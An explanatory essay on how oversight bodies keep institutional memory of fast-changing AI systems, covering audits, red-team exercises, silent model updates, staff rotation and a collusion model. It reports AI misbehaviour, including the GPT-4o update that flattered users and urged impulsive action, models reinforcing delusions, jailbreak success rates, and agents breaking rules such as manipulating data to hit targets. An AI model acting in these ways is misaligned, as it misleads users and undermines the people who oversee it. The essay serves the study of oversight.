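# Institutional memory and continuity in the oversight of fast-changing AI systems

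## One-off assessments, standing bodies and what continuity means

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems change them many times a year. Most outside checks of those systems are one-off events in which a group runs tests or hears witnesses, writes a report and leaves. This puts institutional memory, the knowledge an oversight body retains of its past work, at risk. It is unclear whether a series of separate checks can keep track of a system that keeps changing, or whether the job needs permanent bodies with members who stay.

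A one-off assessment is an examination of a system by a group that disbands or leaves after reporting. A standing body is an organisation or panel that keeps its mandate from one assessment to the next, whether or not its members change. An agency that replaces its whole staff in two years is still a standing body, though the new staff may know very little about their predecessors' work.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed outside assessment of the most capable AI systems as of December 2025. They found one-off "snapshots" and companies that frequently updated their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess them. Several of them work at organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in more being done. That stake matters more when judging their proposals than their description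 of current practice.

### Red-team exercises, audits and citizen panels

In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to learn how it fails. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. Red-teaming a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own) mostly means typing requests designed to draw out wrong or harmful answers. The exercises vary a great deal in size and membership. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts past exercises by whether they had fewer than a hundred participants, hundreds, or a thousand or more, and separates professional red-teamers from subject experts and paid crowdworkers.

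The developer often commissions the exercise and has its own employees or a hired firm carry it out. Some of the practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) worked at outsourcing firms contracted to test other companies' systems. Public agencies commission exercises too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three from 2024, all run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The first, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, enrolled 457 adult US residents, who tried to get harmful food advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. For the second, held at a cybersecurity conference that October, the organisers picked a team from the 30 highest scorers to test office software from four model owners. In the third, with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority,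 participants looked for cultural and linguistic bias across nine countries and languages.

When an exercise like this ends, the participants go home, usually leaving behind a log of attacks and a report. Sometimes they leave other material too, such as the Singapore exercise's data for building new benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule). These records don't guarantee that anyone will repair the faults. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming becomes a performance unless the organisation tracks each finding, fixes it and checks that the fix has not broken something else. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), cybersecurity teams have strong reporting habits, while AI red teams often have no explicit arrangement for holding either side to account.

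An audit checks an organisation against a claim or a standard. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. After a light audit of an AI system, auditors might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. In a deeper audit, they would also examine how the company decides that a product is safe to release.

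*Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, distinguishes government bodies that do the work themselves, auditors a government appoints, auditors the company selects, and the company's internal auditors. A firm the company selects can add staff quickly, but it has a reason to be lenient because it wants to be selected again. A government body is more independent but slower to expand. An audit produces a report, which outsiders may see only in summary, and working papers, which the auditor keeps. The terms of AI audits are currently set in confidential contracts, and some developers do not name their assessors.

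A citizen panel judges which uses of a system are acceptable and under what conditions, but it rarely tests anything. Organisers, usually acting for a government or a public institution, draw a few dozen residents by lot, give them time with experts and with each other, and ask for recommendations, for instance on whether the police should use facial recognition. The recommendations outlast the panel, but no member has a mandate to check a year later whether the system still matches the one they heard about.

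### What counts as a new version

An AI product is a model plus the software around it. The model consists largely of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how it responds. A developer can replace the model with one that has entirely new weights, or train the existing model further on new examples, which changes the weights while the product's name stays the same.

Other changes don't alter the model's weights. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and an employee can rewrite it in minutes. A new tool, such as web search or the ability to send email, lets a system that could only give bad advice act on that advice. A developer may also tighten or loosen the filters that block dangerous requests, or remove them for selected customers. Users also find new uses for a system even when nobody has edited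 it.

A product's name is a poor guide to whether an old assessment still applies. A better guide is whether there has been a material change, meaning one large enough that people can no longer rely on the earlier assessment. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every certificate to list the conditions it rests on, including the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system. They concede that the field has no agreed test of how big a change must be to require a new assessment, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for materiality. Without such a test, it is hard to run event-triggered reviews, which are new assessments set off by a release, an incident or another defined change rather than by the calendar.

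To decide whether a change is material, someone also has to know, or be able to look up, how the system behaved before.

### The four stores of institutional memory

The standard academic account of organisational memory comes from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) quotes their definition of it as stored information from an organisation's past "that can be brought to bear on present decisions". Because the information must be usable in present decisions, test results that no one can find or interpret do not qualify.

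Walsh and Ungson named five places where an organisation retains information: individuals, its culture, its procedures for turning inputs into outputs, its structure, and the physical layout of the workplace. In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson note that this list omits internal archives such as databases and paper files, and they assume this was an oversight. The political scientist Christopher Pollitt's later list for government does include them. *Is institutional memory in decline?* (Cosstick, 2021) gives his list as staff experience, filing systems, routines, and the norms of the institution's culture.

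For the oversight of AI, four stores cover most of this ground.

- **People.** An examiner may recall that last year's repair blocked a dangerous request in English and missed the same request in Portuguese.
- **Records.** These include the prompts that testers tried, the answers they got, the exact version and settings, and the reasons for each judgement.
- **Tools.** A test script with last year's Portuguese request in it lets a newcomer repeat the check without knowing the story behind it. Procedures belong here too, since they also build past lessons into the way people work.
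- **Working relations.** Examiners know which colleague understands biology, and which engineer at the developer will give a straight answer.

The grouping is close to the one in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough*, which drew on interviews about 22 business projects and also counted a company's products as a store of knowledge. The interviewees used databases mainly when a colleague had pointed them to a particular item. One-time projects were the hardest to learn from. Investment banks, for example, would gather experts to devise an unusual deal for a client, then lose the method when the team broke up. A red team that disbands after its report is in much the same position. However, the evidence comes from interviews with business staff, and nobody measured how much knowledge was lost.

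In an 18-month study of a company's telephone helpline, Ackerman and Halverson observed how employees used several stores of information together. In the first few exchanges of one call, an employee used three software systems, the telephone system's queue and a scrap of paper. Her skill lay largely in knowing which source to consult next. If the same is true of AI testing, good records lose some of their value once everyone who knows how to use them has left.

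Scholars disagree about how far files can stand in for people. *Singular Memory or Institutional Memories?* (Corbett, Grube and colleagues, 2017) draws on 40 interviews about four government policies in three countries. It distinguishes "static" memory, which is held in documents, from "dynamic" memory, which people keep alive by retelling and reinterpreting what happened. The paper favours dynamic memory but keeps a place for documents. It also cites older work on how memory can narrow the range of solutions an institution considers. Dennis Grube has suggested that some "creative forgetting" may help innovation, and Cosstick reports him admitting that researchers do not really know yet what happens when institutional memory in government changes.

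### Scrutiny, people and records can lapse separately

"Continuity" refers to different things that don't always occur together. Suppose a public agency has a team of five that tests a medical chatbot after every major update and keeps a full log.

In one case, the developer withdraws access and two updates go out with no outside test. The five examiners remain and their log is intact, but scrutiny has lapsed. In another, all five resign in the spring, and their replacements use the log and test the next update on schedule. Scrutiny and records continue despite the change of staff. In a third, the team stays and the tests go ahead, but a confidentiality agreement obliges the agency to delete its results when each contract ends. The examiners can then check the developer's account of what has improved only against their own memory.

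The same organiser ran the 2024 exercises that Kennedy and colleagues describe, and some participants carried their experience from the first event into the second. Each event tested different applications, however, so this continuity of people did not give any one product continuous scrutiny.

### Knowledge of the system, closeness to its maker

Tenure is how long the same person or firm has been examining the same organisation. Long tenure lets an examiner learn where a system tends to break and whose assurances to trust, but it also brings the examiner closer to the people who made the system.

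Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, describe the dilemma for business regulation in general. The features of regulatory encounters that encourage cooperation often encourage capture and corruption too, and the usual remedies, including rotating staff, hinder cooperation. This is partly because each side has more reason to deal fairly today if it expects to meet the other again. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public interest groups a real role as a third party. They also conclude that some forms of capture are desirable, which they call surprising. They acknowledge that their argument is theoretical and ask others to find out where it holds.

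Regulatory capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees. It need not involve a bribe. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, model firms that prefer to hold out the prospect of a well-paid job, because everyone can see that the firm rewards lenient regulators. Familiarity is closeness built by repeated contact, which may dull attention or loyalty to the task without any bribe or favour. An examiner who has heard the same explanation for an odd result four times may stop checking it. A ban on taking jobs with the developer addresses one route to capture, but it doesn't prevent familiarity from making an examiner less attentive.

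Rotation, the rule or practice of replacing the examiner after a set time or number of visits, is meant to address both problems. Its supporters also expect a "fresh look" effect, in which a new examiner detects more than the previous one would have. But rotation loses whatever the departing examiner knew and had not written down or passed on. Inspection records and studies of auditor rotation give some evidence on how these effects balance.

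Staggered terms, which end at different times so that only some members leave at once, reduce the loss of institutional memory. On a panel of nine with three-year terms, three seats can fall vacant each year, leaving six members to brief the newcomers. If all nine terms ended together, the whole panel could leave on one day. Even with staggered terms, all nine original members may be gone after three years, and knowledge from the first year survives only if members have passed it on or recorded it.

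### Four designs

The least permanent arrangement is a series of one-off assessments, each by a new group. The new people owe the developer nothing and have not yet become used to overlooking problems. Brundage and colleagues prefer a broad pool of auditors to a small set of repeat ones, partly because different auditors bring different methods and no single failure undermines everything. Kennedy and colleagues value public exercises because they can draw on the range of backgrounds in a whole country. But each group has to learn the system from scratch, and somebody has to keep commissioning the next assessment.

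A standing body with stable members avoids both problems. Its staff can compare this year's model with last year's directly, and they do not have to renegotiate access from scratch. But it is expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union, a figure they call a rough first approximation. A standing body is also the design most exposed to familiarity and capture. Independent funding and limits on later employment may reduce the danger, but staff would still have years of contact with the developers they oversee.

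Rotating the members of a standing body is the obvious compromise. Members serve fixed terms or move between the companies they examine, while the body keeps its mandate, files and tools. Rotation depends on finding qualified replacements, and few AI experts have never worked for a leading developer or held its shares. Also, if the examiners change every few years and the developer's engineers do not, the people who have known the system longest all work for the company under examination.

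Continuous monitoring with good records depends least on how long anyone stays in their job. Software repeats a set of tests on a system in use, logs each change and alerts a person when behaviour moves outside agreed limits. It can do this more often than any human team could. But a fixed test finds only the kinds of failure its designers thought of, and a developer can make the results worthless by training its model on the test questions. The checks also depend on the developer honestly reporting data from its systems. Even at the second-highest of their four levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues have to assume that the monitoring works as intended.

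Few people propose using only one of these approaches. Brundage and colleagues propose deep assessments of things like governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviews after major releases and incidents, and automated checks on whatever changes fastest. A lead auditor would pull the evidence together, so one firm would hold much of the institutional memory.

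## How quickly an assessment of an AI system goes out of date

How often outsiders need to examine an AI system depends on how long their findings stay true. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who asked a system the same questions twice, weeks or months apart, and compared the answers.

### GPT-4 in the spring of 2023

The best-known comparison concerns models that are now several generations old. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models then behind ChatGPT, on eight sets of tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, about the same as guessing at random, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

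Safety-related behaviour also changed. The researchers wrote 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21 of them in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June. When the questions were wrapped in a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June. By June, a safety report from March would have overstated how often GPT-4 answered such questions and, for the plain versions, slightly understated how often GPT-3.5 did.

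Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the paper by Chen and colleagues showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not its capability. Many readers had taken it as proof that the model was getting worse. A model acquires its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training. Developers then regularly repeat cheaper training that changes how it responds. The June programs failed largely because GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

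The prime-number result is harder to interpret. The first version of the paper tested only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored perfectly. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always "composite". A later version of the paper added composites and still found a large drop. But its composites included even numbers and multiples of five, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30. A model that checked only for easy divisors and otherwise answered "prime" would do well on the paper's composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. So there is strong evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, which is mostly what a red team reports, but only weak evidence that it lost an ability.

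A model's answers can also change more than its score does. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some mistakes and made new ones. To measure how much answers vary without an update, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Between runs of the same version, 2.8% and 7.0% of answers changed, compared with 27% between the March and June versions.

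Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* quotes OpenAI's July 2023 statement that updates had improved most metrics but might have made performance worse on some tasks.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

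A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains why the company's checks failed. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. The standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before release tracked sycophancy. Some of the experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch said that it "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

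An outside assessor would have had little chance of catching the faulty update. OpenAI expected it to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It was in use for about five days, and even a light audit takes weeks. An audit report finished on 23 April would have been inaccurate on the 25th and, for most purposes, accurate again on the 30th.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Assessors usually identify a system by the name under which the developer offers it. Several recent studies suggest that this isn't enough.

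Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had a language model play a user with delusions or conspiracy theories and hold 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT models, some of them through the API. Sam Paech, a co-author, had run the same 14 opening prompts on GPT-5 in August 2025, just after its launch. GPT-5 then showed roughly ten times as many harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful ones, such as pushing back. In early October, the model offered under the same name showed roughly the reverse proportions.

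The sample is small, but GPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates, so a difference in method is less likely to have caused the reversal. OpenAI probably changed the version behind the other model's name, which ended in "latest" and pointed to whichever version the company had currently chosen. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that all the attention to benchmarking models for safety is "practically for naught". That goes too far, given that one of their two models stayed much the same.

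They also found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often through the ordinary chat window as through the API. Most researchers test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, so their results may never have applied to the product the public uses.

Developers also offer dated "snapshots" of a model, which are supposed to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same experiment on an August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The experiment measured how strongly a model that scores other AI agents shapes those agents' preferences. The effect appeared in all eight May runs and none of the June runs. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update to the model and fairly describes this as one documented case.

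A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes this happening with a model whose weights the vendor had fixed. A layer of software between the user and the weights routes requests, screens them for safety and selects the output, and the vendor reserves the right to alter that layer. Over the period studied, the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary medicine. One component of the bias measurement halved while a closely related one did not change, so a single summary score could have missed the shift. The paper recommends recording the date of every test as well as the model's name.

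Some of the evidence for silent change is much weaker. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code generated by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. Language models vary from run to run, so this could easily be chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the main studies of drift and finds that none of them reports the resolution of its measurement, the smallest change it could detect. This omission hardly matters when an effect disappears altogether, as it did between May and June 2026, but it leaves no way to tell whether a small change came from the system or from the measurement.

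### Safety scores from one generation to the next

Full replacements are easier to study because the developer announces them. A new generation is often no safer than the last.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested two generations of four model families with the same 726 hostile prompts, written by 26 professional red-teamers. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 19% to 27% between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and from 9% to 19% between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5. It fell from 62% to 55% for Mistral's Pixtral models and from 39% to 34% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Between the two GPT models, the success rate tripled for attacks that used images, from 9% to 27%, but fell slightly for text-only attacks. Seventeen people rated the first round and 12 rated the second, which may account for some of the differences.

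Another test, from *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), gives AI agents a performance target that is easiest to reach by breaking a rule, for example by manipulating data. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the rate of serious violations fell in five and rose in four. Only two changes were larger than sampling noise, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT. The other seven pairs may have been stable, or may have changed by amounts too small to detect with 40 scenarios.

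Progress can also reverse and then resume. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used automated attacks on Google's Gemma models and found success rates of 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. An auditor who examined only Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 would have reported a modest improvement and missed the setback in between. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found the same pattern in the security of AI-written code. For three Chinese developers, the gap between working code and secure code narrowed from the first model to the newest but widened for a period in between, which a comparison of only those two models would not show.

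*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), by contrast, finds that models from one family resemble each other across generations more than they resemble models from other families. For instance, the rate of unsafe answers on a test about toxic language stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. The paper concludes that a single snapshot can reasonably represent a family if its developer keeps the same approach in later training. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) finds that violations fell consistently in newer releases of Claude and GPT, two of the families that got worse in Ford and colleagues' test.

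These results are compatible if the broad character of a developer's models lasts longer than any particular failure rate. Ford and colleagues' own data fit this explanation, since the four families ranked in the same order, from safest to least safe, in both generations. A finding that one family refuses more than its rivals may hold for years, but a finding that a kind of attack works 9% of the time probably won't hold after the next release.

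### How much of the year an annual audit covers

A simple sum gives a feel for the problem. It is an illustration and not an estimate for any real system. Suppose that material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of L a year, and that an auditor describes the system perfectly on 1 January. The chance that no material change has arrived by a fraction t of the year is e^(−Lt). Averaged over the whole year, the share of time for which the audit describes the current version is

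(1 − e^(−L))/L.

With one material change a year, a perfect annual audit would stay current for an average of 63% of the year. With six changes, that falls to 17%, or about two months, and with twelve, to 8%, or about one month. Auditing more often helps, but audits have to keep pace with the developer's changes. At six changes a year, a perfect audit every quarter would still be current only 52% of the time.

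A real figure for L is hard to find because developers don't label their changes as material. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year or so. If all five were material, an annual audit would have described the current version for about 20% of the year, and for less if any changes to tools, filters or system prompts were also material.

The sum overstates how quickly an audit goes out of date, because it counts the whole audit as worthless once anything material changes, and many findings would still hold. If a model could explain a dangerous laboratory technique in January, a change to its tone in March probably didn't remove that knowledge, even if the model is now less likely to share it. The way a company is run also changes more slowly than the way its models behave, so an annual check on who has the power to stop a release might hold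 for nearly the whole year. Changes probably also cluster around product launches, which leaves longer periods without change than the sum implies.

In another way it is too optimistic, because real audits take time. If testing and writing up take three weeks and the system changes six times a year, there is a 29% chance that it will have changed before the report is finished.

### Matching the audit to the pace of change

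Brundage and colleagues try to deal with this by separating how sure an auditor is from how long the conclusion stays valid. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At higher levels, auditors take less on trust, examine more of the company and do more to keep the conclusion current. They describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | How it deals with later changes | Cost |
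|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through the API, and a few internal documents | It doesn't; conclusions have a "short half-life" | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Checks that the model in use is the one examined | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, records and decisions | Monitors continuously and downgrades certificates after material changes | Several million dollars a year |
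| 4. Very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Monitors in ways designed to defeat deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for all the most capable systems, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. So the kind of audit they expected to be most common is also the kind that goes out of date fastest.

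How often each check happens should depend on how fast the thing it examines changes, which is the reason for combining periodic deep reviews, event-triggered reviews and automated monitoring. A training run can trigger a review even before any release.

An assessment's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions fail. For example, a certificate might cover a model with its filters on and no web access. If the developer then switched on web search, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues want developers to tell auditors about changes in advance, but they also caution auditors against overreacting to every change. A simpler version of the scheme would give every certificate an expiry date.

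There is no consensus on which changes to an AI system should trigger re-certification. The disagreement has a technical cause as well as a political one. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews conducted in 2022 with 26 people who build, assess or study AI systems. Even experts struggled to say whether retraining on new data had changed a system slightly or substantially. Data that they expected to matter sometimes had little effect, and they could not predict which data would matter. According to the interviewees, many organisations avoid retraining their systems for fear of making them worse. Most of the systems they discussed were probably simpler than today's, so the problem is unlikely to be easier now.

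Measuring the effect of a change is more practical than guessing it from the cause. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the old and new versions on the same requests and counting how often the outcome differs. An outcome might be answering, refusing, passing the request to a human or authorising an action. A difference shows the assessor where to look, though the new version may be the better one. The measure misses cases where both versions answer but the new answer is worse. Someone also has to decide how large a difference should trigger a full review.

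### A new assessment at every material change

If findings go out of date when the system changes, it makes sense to reassess the system then and leave it alone otherwise. This is the strongest argument for one-off assessments. They don't require a permanent body, and they direct effort to the moments when something new could have gone wrong. The organiser can choose specialists to suit each change, such as biologists when a model has learned more biology or security experts when it gains access to a company's files. Each team also arrives without years of friendly contact with the developer.

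The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes part of this argument. The forum is an association of leading AI developers, so it has an interest in limiting outside scrutiny and keeping it under its members' control. Still, its practical points are reasonable. Few experts have both knowledge of a dangerous field and skill in testing models, and hiring them when needed saves a developer from maintaining large permanent teams for every possible risk.

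Suppose that, in the earlier illustration with six material changes a year, a new three-week assessment starts immediately after each change. A finished report then describes the current version whenever at least three weeks have passed since the last change, which is e^(−6 × 3/52), or 71%, of the time, compared with 17% for the annual audit. Whether this would save money is less clear. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, six of the lightest audits would cost between $1.8 million and $3.6 million a year, not far from their estimate for continuous oversight.

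The 71% also assumes that someone reports every material change, and at present only the developer can do that. The GPT-4o update would have gone unreported because OpenAI sincerely thought it was minor. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates. A developer racing its competitors has an ongoing incentive to classify a change as minor when calling it material would trigger three weeks of outside testing. If developers declared only half of their material changes, the share in the illustration would fall from 71% to 35%. Laws that require developers to hire auditors don't solve this problem unless they also specify who decides which changes are material.

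Gradual drift is a problem even with an honest developer. If a rule calls for a new assessment when an update alters more than 5% of outcomes, ten updates that each alter 2% could change up to a fifth of outcomes without triggering one. The remedy is to compare each version with the last one that outsiders assessed, rather than the previous version. Somebody has to keep the assessed version, or at least its answers, for those comparisons.

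An assessment can go out of date even when nobody has updated the AI system. Brecker and colleagues describe the case of Instacart, a grocery service whose system for predicting which products were in stock or could replace missing ones had passed an assessment. In March 2020, the pandemic changed what people bought, and the system's accuracy dropped from 93% to 61%. Because Instacart had not changed the system, a rule requiring reassessment only after a new release would not have triggered one.

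Results from different teams are also hard to compare, which the Frontier Model Forum attributes to a lack of technical standards. To repeat another team's test, assessors need a nearly identical model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and they often have neither. If one team reports a failure rate of 8% in January and another reports 14% in June, the developer may have made the system worse, or the second team may have been better at making it fail.

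Results from two tests may not be comparable even when the same organisation runs both. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 7.57 percentage points, compared with 19.8 in an earlier release. It warns against taking the drop as evidence that models have become safer, because the systems, prompts, attacks and scoring had all changed. Mitra got rates two to three times as high from the same models by counting every answer that wasn't a refusal, instead of only the harmful ones. The generations ranked the same under both rules, but a reader who compared a rate from one version of the paper with a rate from the other would have seen a large improvement that never took place.

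*RADE* suggests testing every update on both a fixed set of questions, so that results are comparable, and a fresh set, so that the system faces something new. New teams could use both sets, but someone has to keep the fixed set out of the developer's training data and preserve the scoring rules and past answers with it. A team that disbands after its report can't do this, so even a series of one-off assessments needs a permanent custodian for its tests and records.

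## Formal models of turnover, learning and collusion

A permanent custodian of tests and records can still rotate its examiners as often as it chooses. Organisation theorists and economists have modelled what a group gains from newcomers, what it loses when experienced people leave, and how prolonged contact with a company can corrupt an official. None of these models is about AI, so their numbers don't carry over. They are mainly useful for showing which facts the right rate of rotation depends on.

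### March's simulation of organisational learning

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation that tries to form a correct picture of the world. Exploitation means using what an organisation already knows, while exploration means trying things that may turn out better or worse.

The simulated world consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. The organisation has 50 members, and each holds a belief about every fact: 1, −1, or 0 for no opinion. There is also a "code", a set of official beliefs like those in a manual. At the start the members' beliefs are random and the code has no opinion on anything. Two things then happen in every round:

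1. Members learn from the code. Wherever a member disagrees with a position in the code, the member adopts that position with probability p1.
2. The organisation updates the code from its best-informed members, those whose beliefs match more of the facts than the code does. If most of them disagree with the code about a fact, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p2)^k, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree. With p2 = 0.5 and a split of seven to four, k is 3 and the chance of a change is 87.5%.

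March ran the simulation 80 times for each setting. Members never check facts themselves. They take their beliefs from the organisation's code, which is updated to match the beliefs of the better-informed members, including their mistakes. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, whether or not the shared beliefs are true. When members adopt the code quickly, learning stops sooner and the organisation ends up knowing less, because the code can improve only while some members' beliefs differ from it. The organisation learned most when the code changed quickly and members adopted it slowly.

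March then let members leave. In each round, every member had a probability p3 of leaving, and a newcomer with random beliefs replaced anyone who left. After 20 rounds, turnover had only made the code less accurate when members adopted it slowly, but moderate turnover had made it more accurate when they adopted it quickly (p1 = 0.9). Newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. But the code already contained most of what the veterans knew, whereas a newcomer was occasionally right about something the code had wrong.

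Turnover mattered most when the world changed. March gave each fact a 2% chance of flipping in each round. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, then fell until it was no better than guessing. Once everyone agreed, there were no differing beliefs left with which to update the code. With 10% of members leaving each round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

Rodan's *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (2005) started from the program March had used and extended the simulation to 200 rounds. In a stable world, the best turnover was only about 1% a round, or one member of 50 every two rounds. Compared with no turnover, the best rate raised knowledge by an average of 8% in a stable world and 42% in a changing one. These figures seem to be percentage points on a scale from chance to complete accuracy, since knowledge in the changing world was zero without turnover.

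Rodan also found that an organisation could keep learning in a changing world without replacing people if members occasionally changed a belief at random, whatever the code said. When they could experiment only on matters where the code had no position, knowledge stayed below 10%. A stable team of AI examiners might get some of the benefit of newcomers by reserving time for attacks that its manual gives no reason to try. It should also be careful about deferring to its longest-serving members. Length of service was a crude but usable guide to who knew most in Rodan's stable world, but in the changing world, the organisation learned less the more it relied on seniority to choose who revised the code.

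Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced the model to one fact, one member and a code, so the best turnover rate could be calculated exactly. In each round, the fact takes a new random value with probability v. With both learning rates at one half, Jo's formula gives a best replacement rate of 11% a round when v is 1%, and 26% when v is 10%. So when the fact changes ten times as often, the best replacement rate is less than two and a half times as high. Even at these rates, Jo's equations imply that the member is right 81% of the time when v is 1% and 61% when v is 10%, compared with 50% for guessing.

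March's exact figures are in some doubt because Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, found disparities between the published description and the program that produced the results. Rodan's agreement with March is only weak support for the figures, because both used the same program. Jo's separate model shows the same general pattern, so that pattern probably doesn't depend on the disparities.

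March's model seems to fit AI oversight only in part. The convergence of beliefs seems realistic, since people who share a manual tend to look for the same faults. But unlike AI examiners, the members of March's organisation cannot observe the world. A team of examiners that reruns its tests after an update may see that an old belief has become false, even if nobody has left. March also assumes that the organisation can tell which members are best informed, which an oversight body might learn only after an incident.

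The model also assumes, unrealistically, that newcomers' beliefs are random. March warned that recruits who already resemble the code would help much less, and many AI examiners come from the same few companies. It might help to let new examiners attack a system for a week before they read their predecessors' files, because in the model an organisation learns more when newcomers absorb the official view slowly.

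It is also unclear whether faster change always calls for more exploration. Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, studied a "multi-armed bandit", a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. If the odds keep changing, what the gambler learns from trying a new machine also goes out of date, so under some conditions it is better to make more use of existing knowledge. *Pack Light on the Move* argues that the gamblers in this model rely on stale evidence, and that some of the conclusions need qualifying once they discard it. Examiners can discard stale evidence only if their records show the date and system version for each result.

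### Why repeated contact makes collusion possible

Collusion is secret cooperation between an examiner and the organisation it examines, at the expense of the people the examiner works for. No court will enforce such a bargain, so each side needs another reason to keep it.

In a simple version, a developer begins each round by giving an official something worth b, such as a paid trip. The official then decides whether to return the favour, perhaps by leaving a finding out of a report. Doing so leaves the official worse off by c, which covers the risk of discovery and any guilt. An official who will never meet the developer again does best to keep the gift and report the finding, so a developer who foresees this gives nothing.

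If they expect to meet every round, the developer can stop the gifts as soon as the official fails to deliver. By cheating, the official saves c now but loses b − c in every later round. Let d be the weight the official puts on the next round compared with this one. The lost rounds are then worth d(b − c) + d²(b − c) + …, which adds up to d(b − c)/(1 − d). The exchange lasts if

c ≤ d(b − c)/(1 − d).

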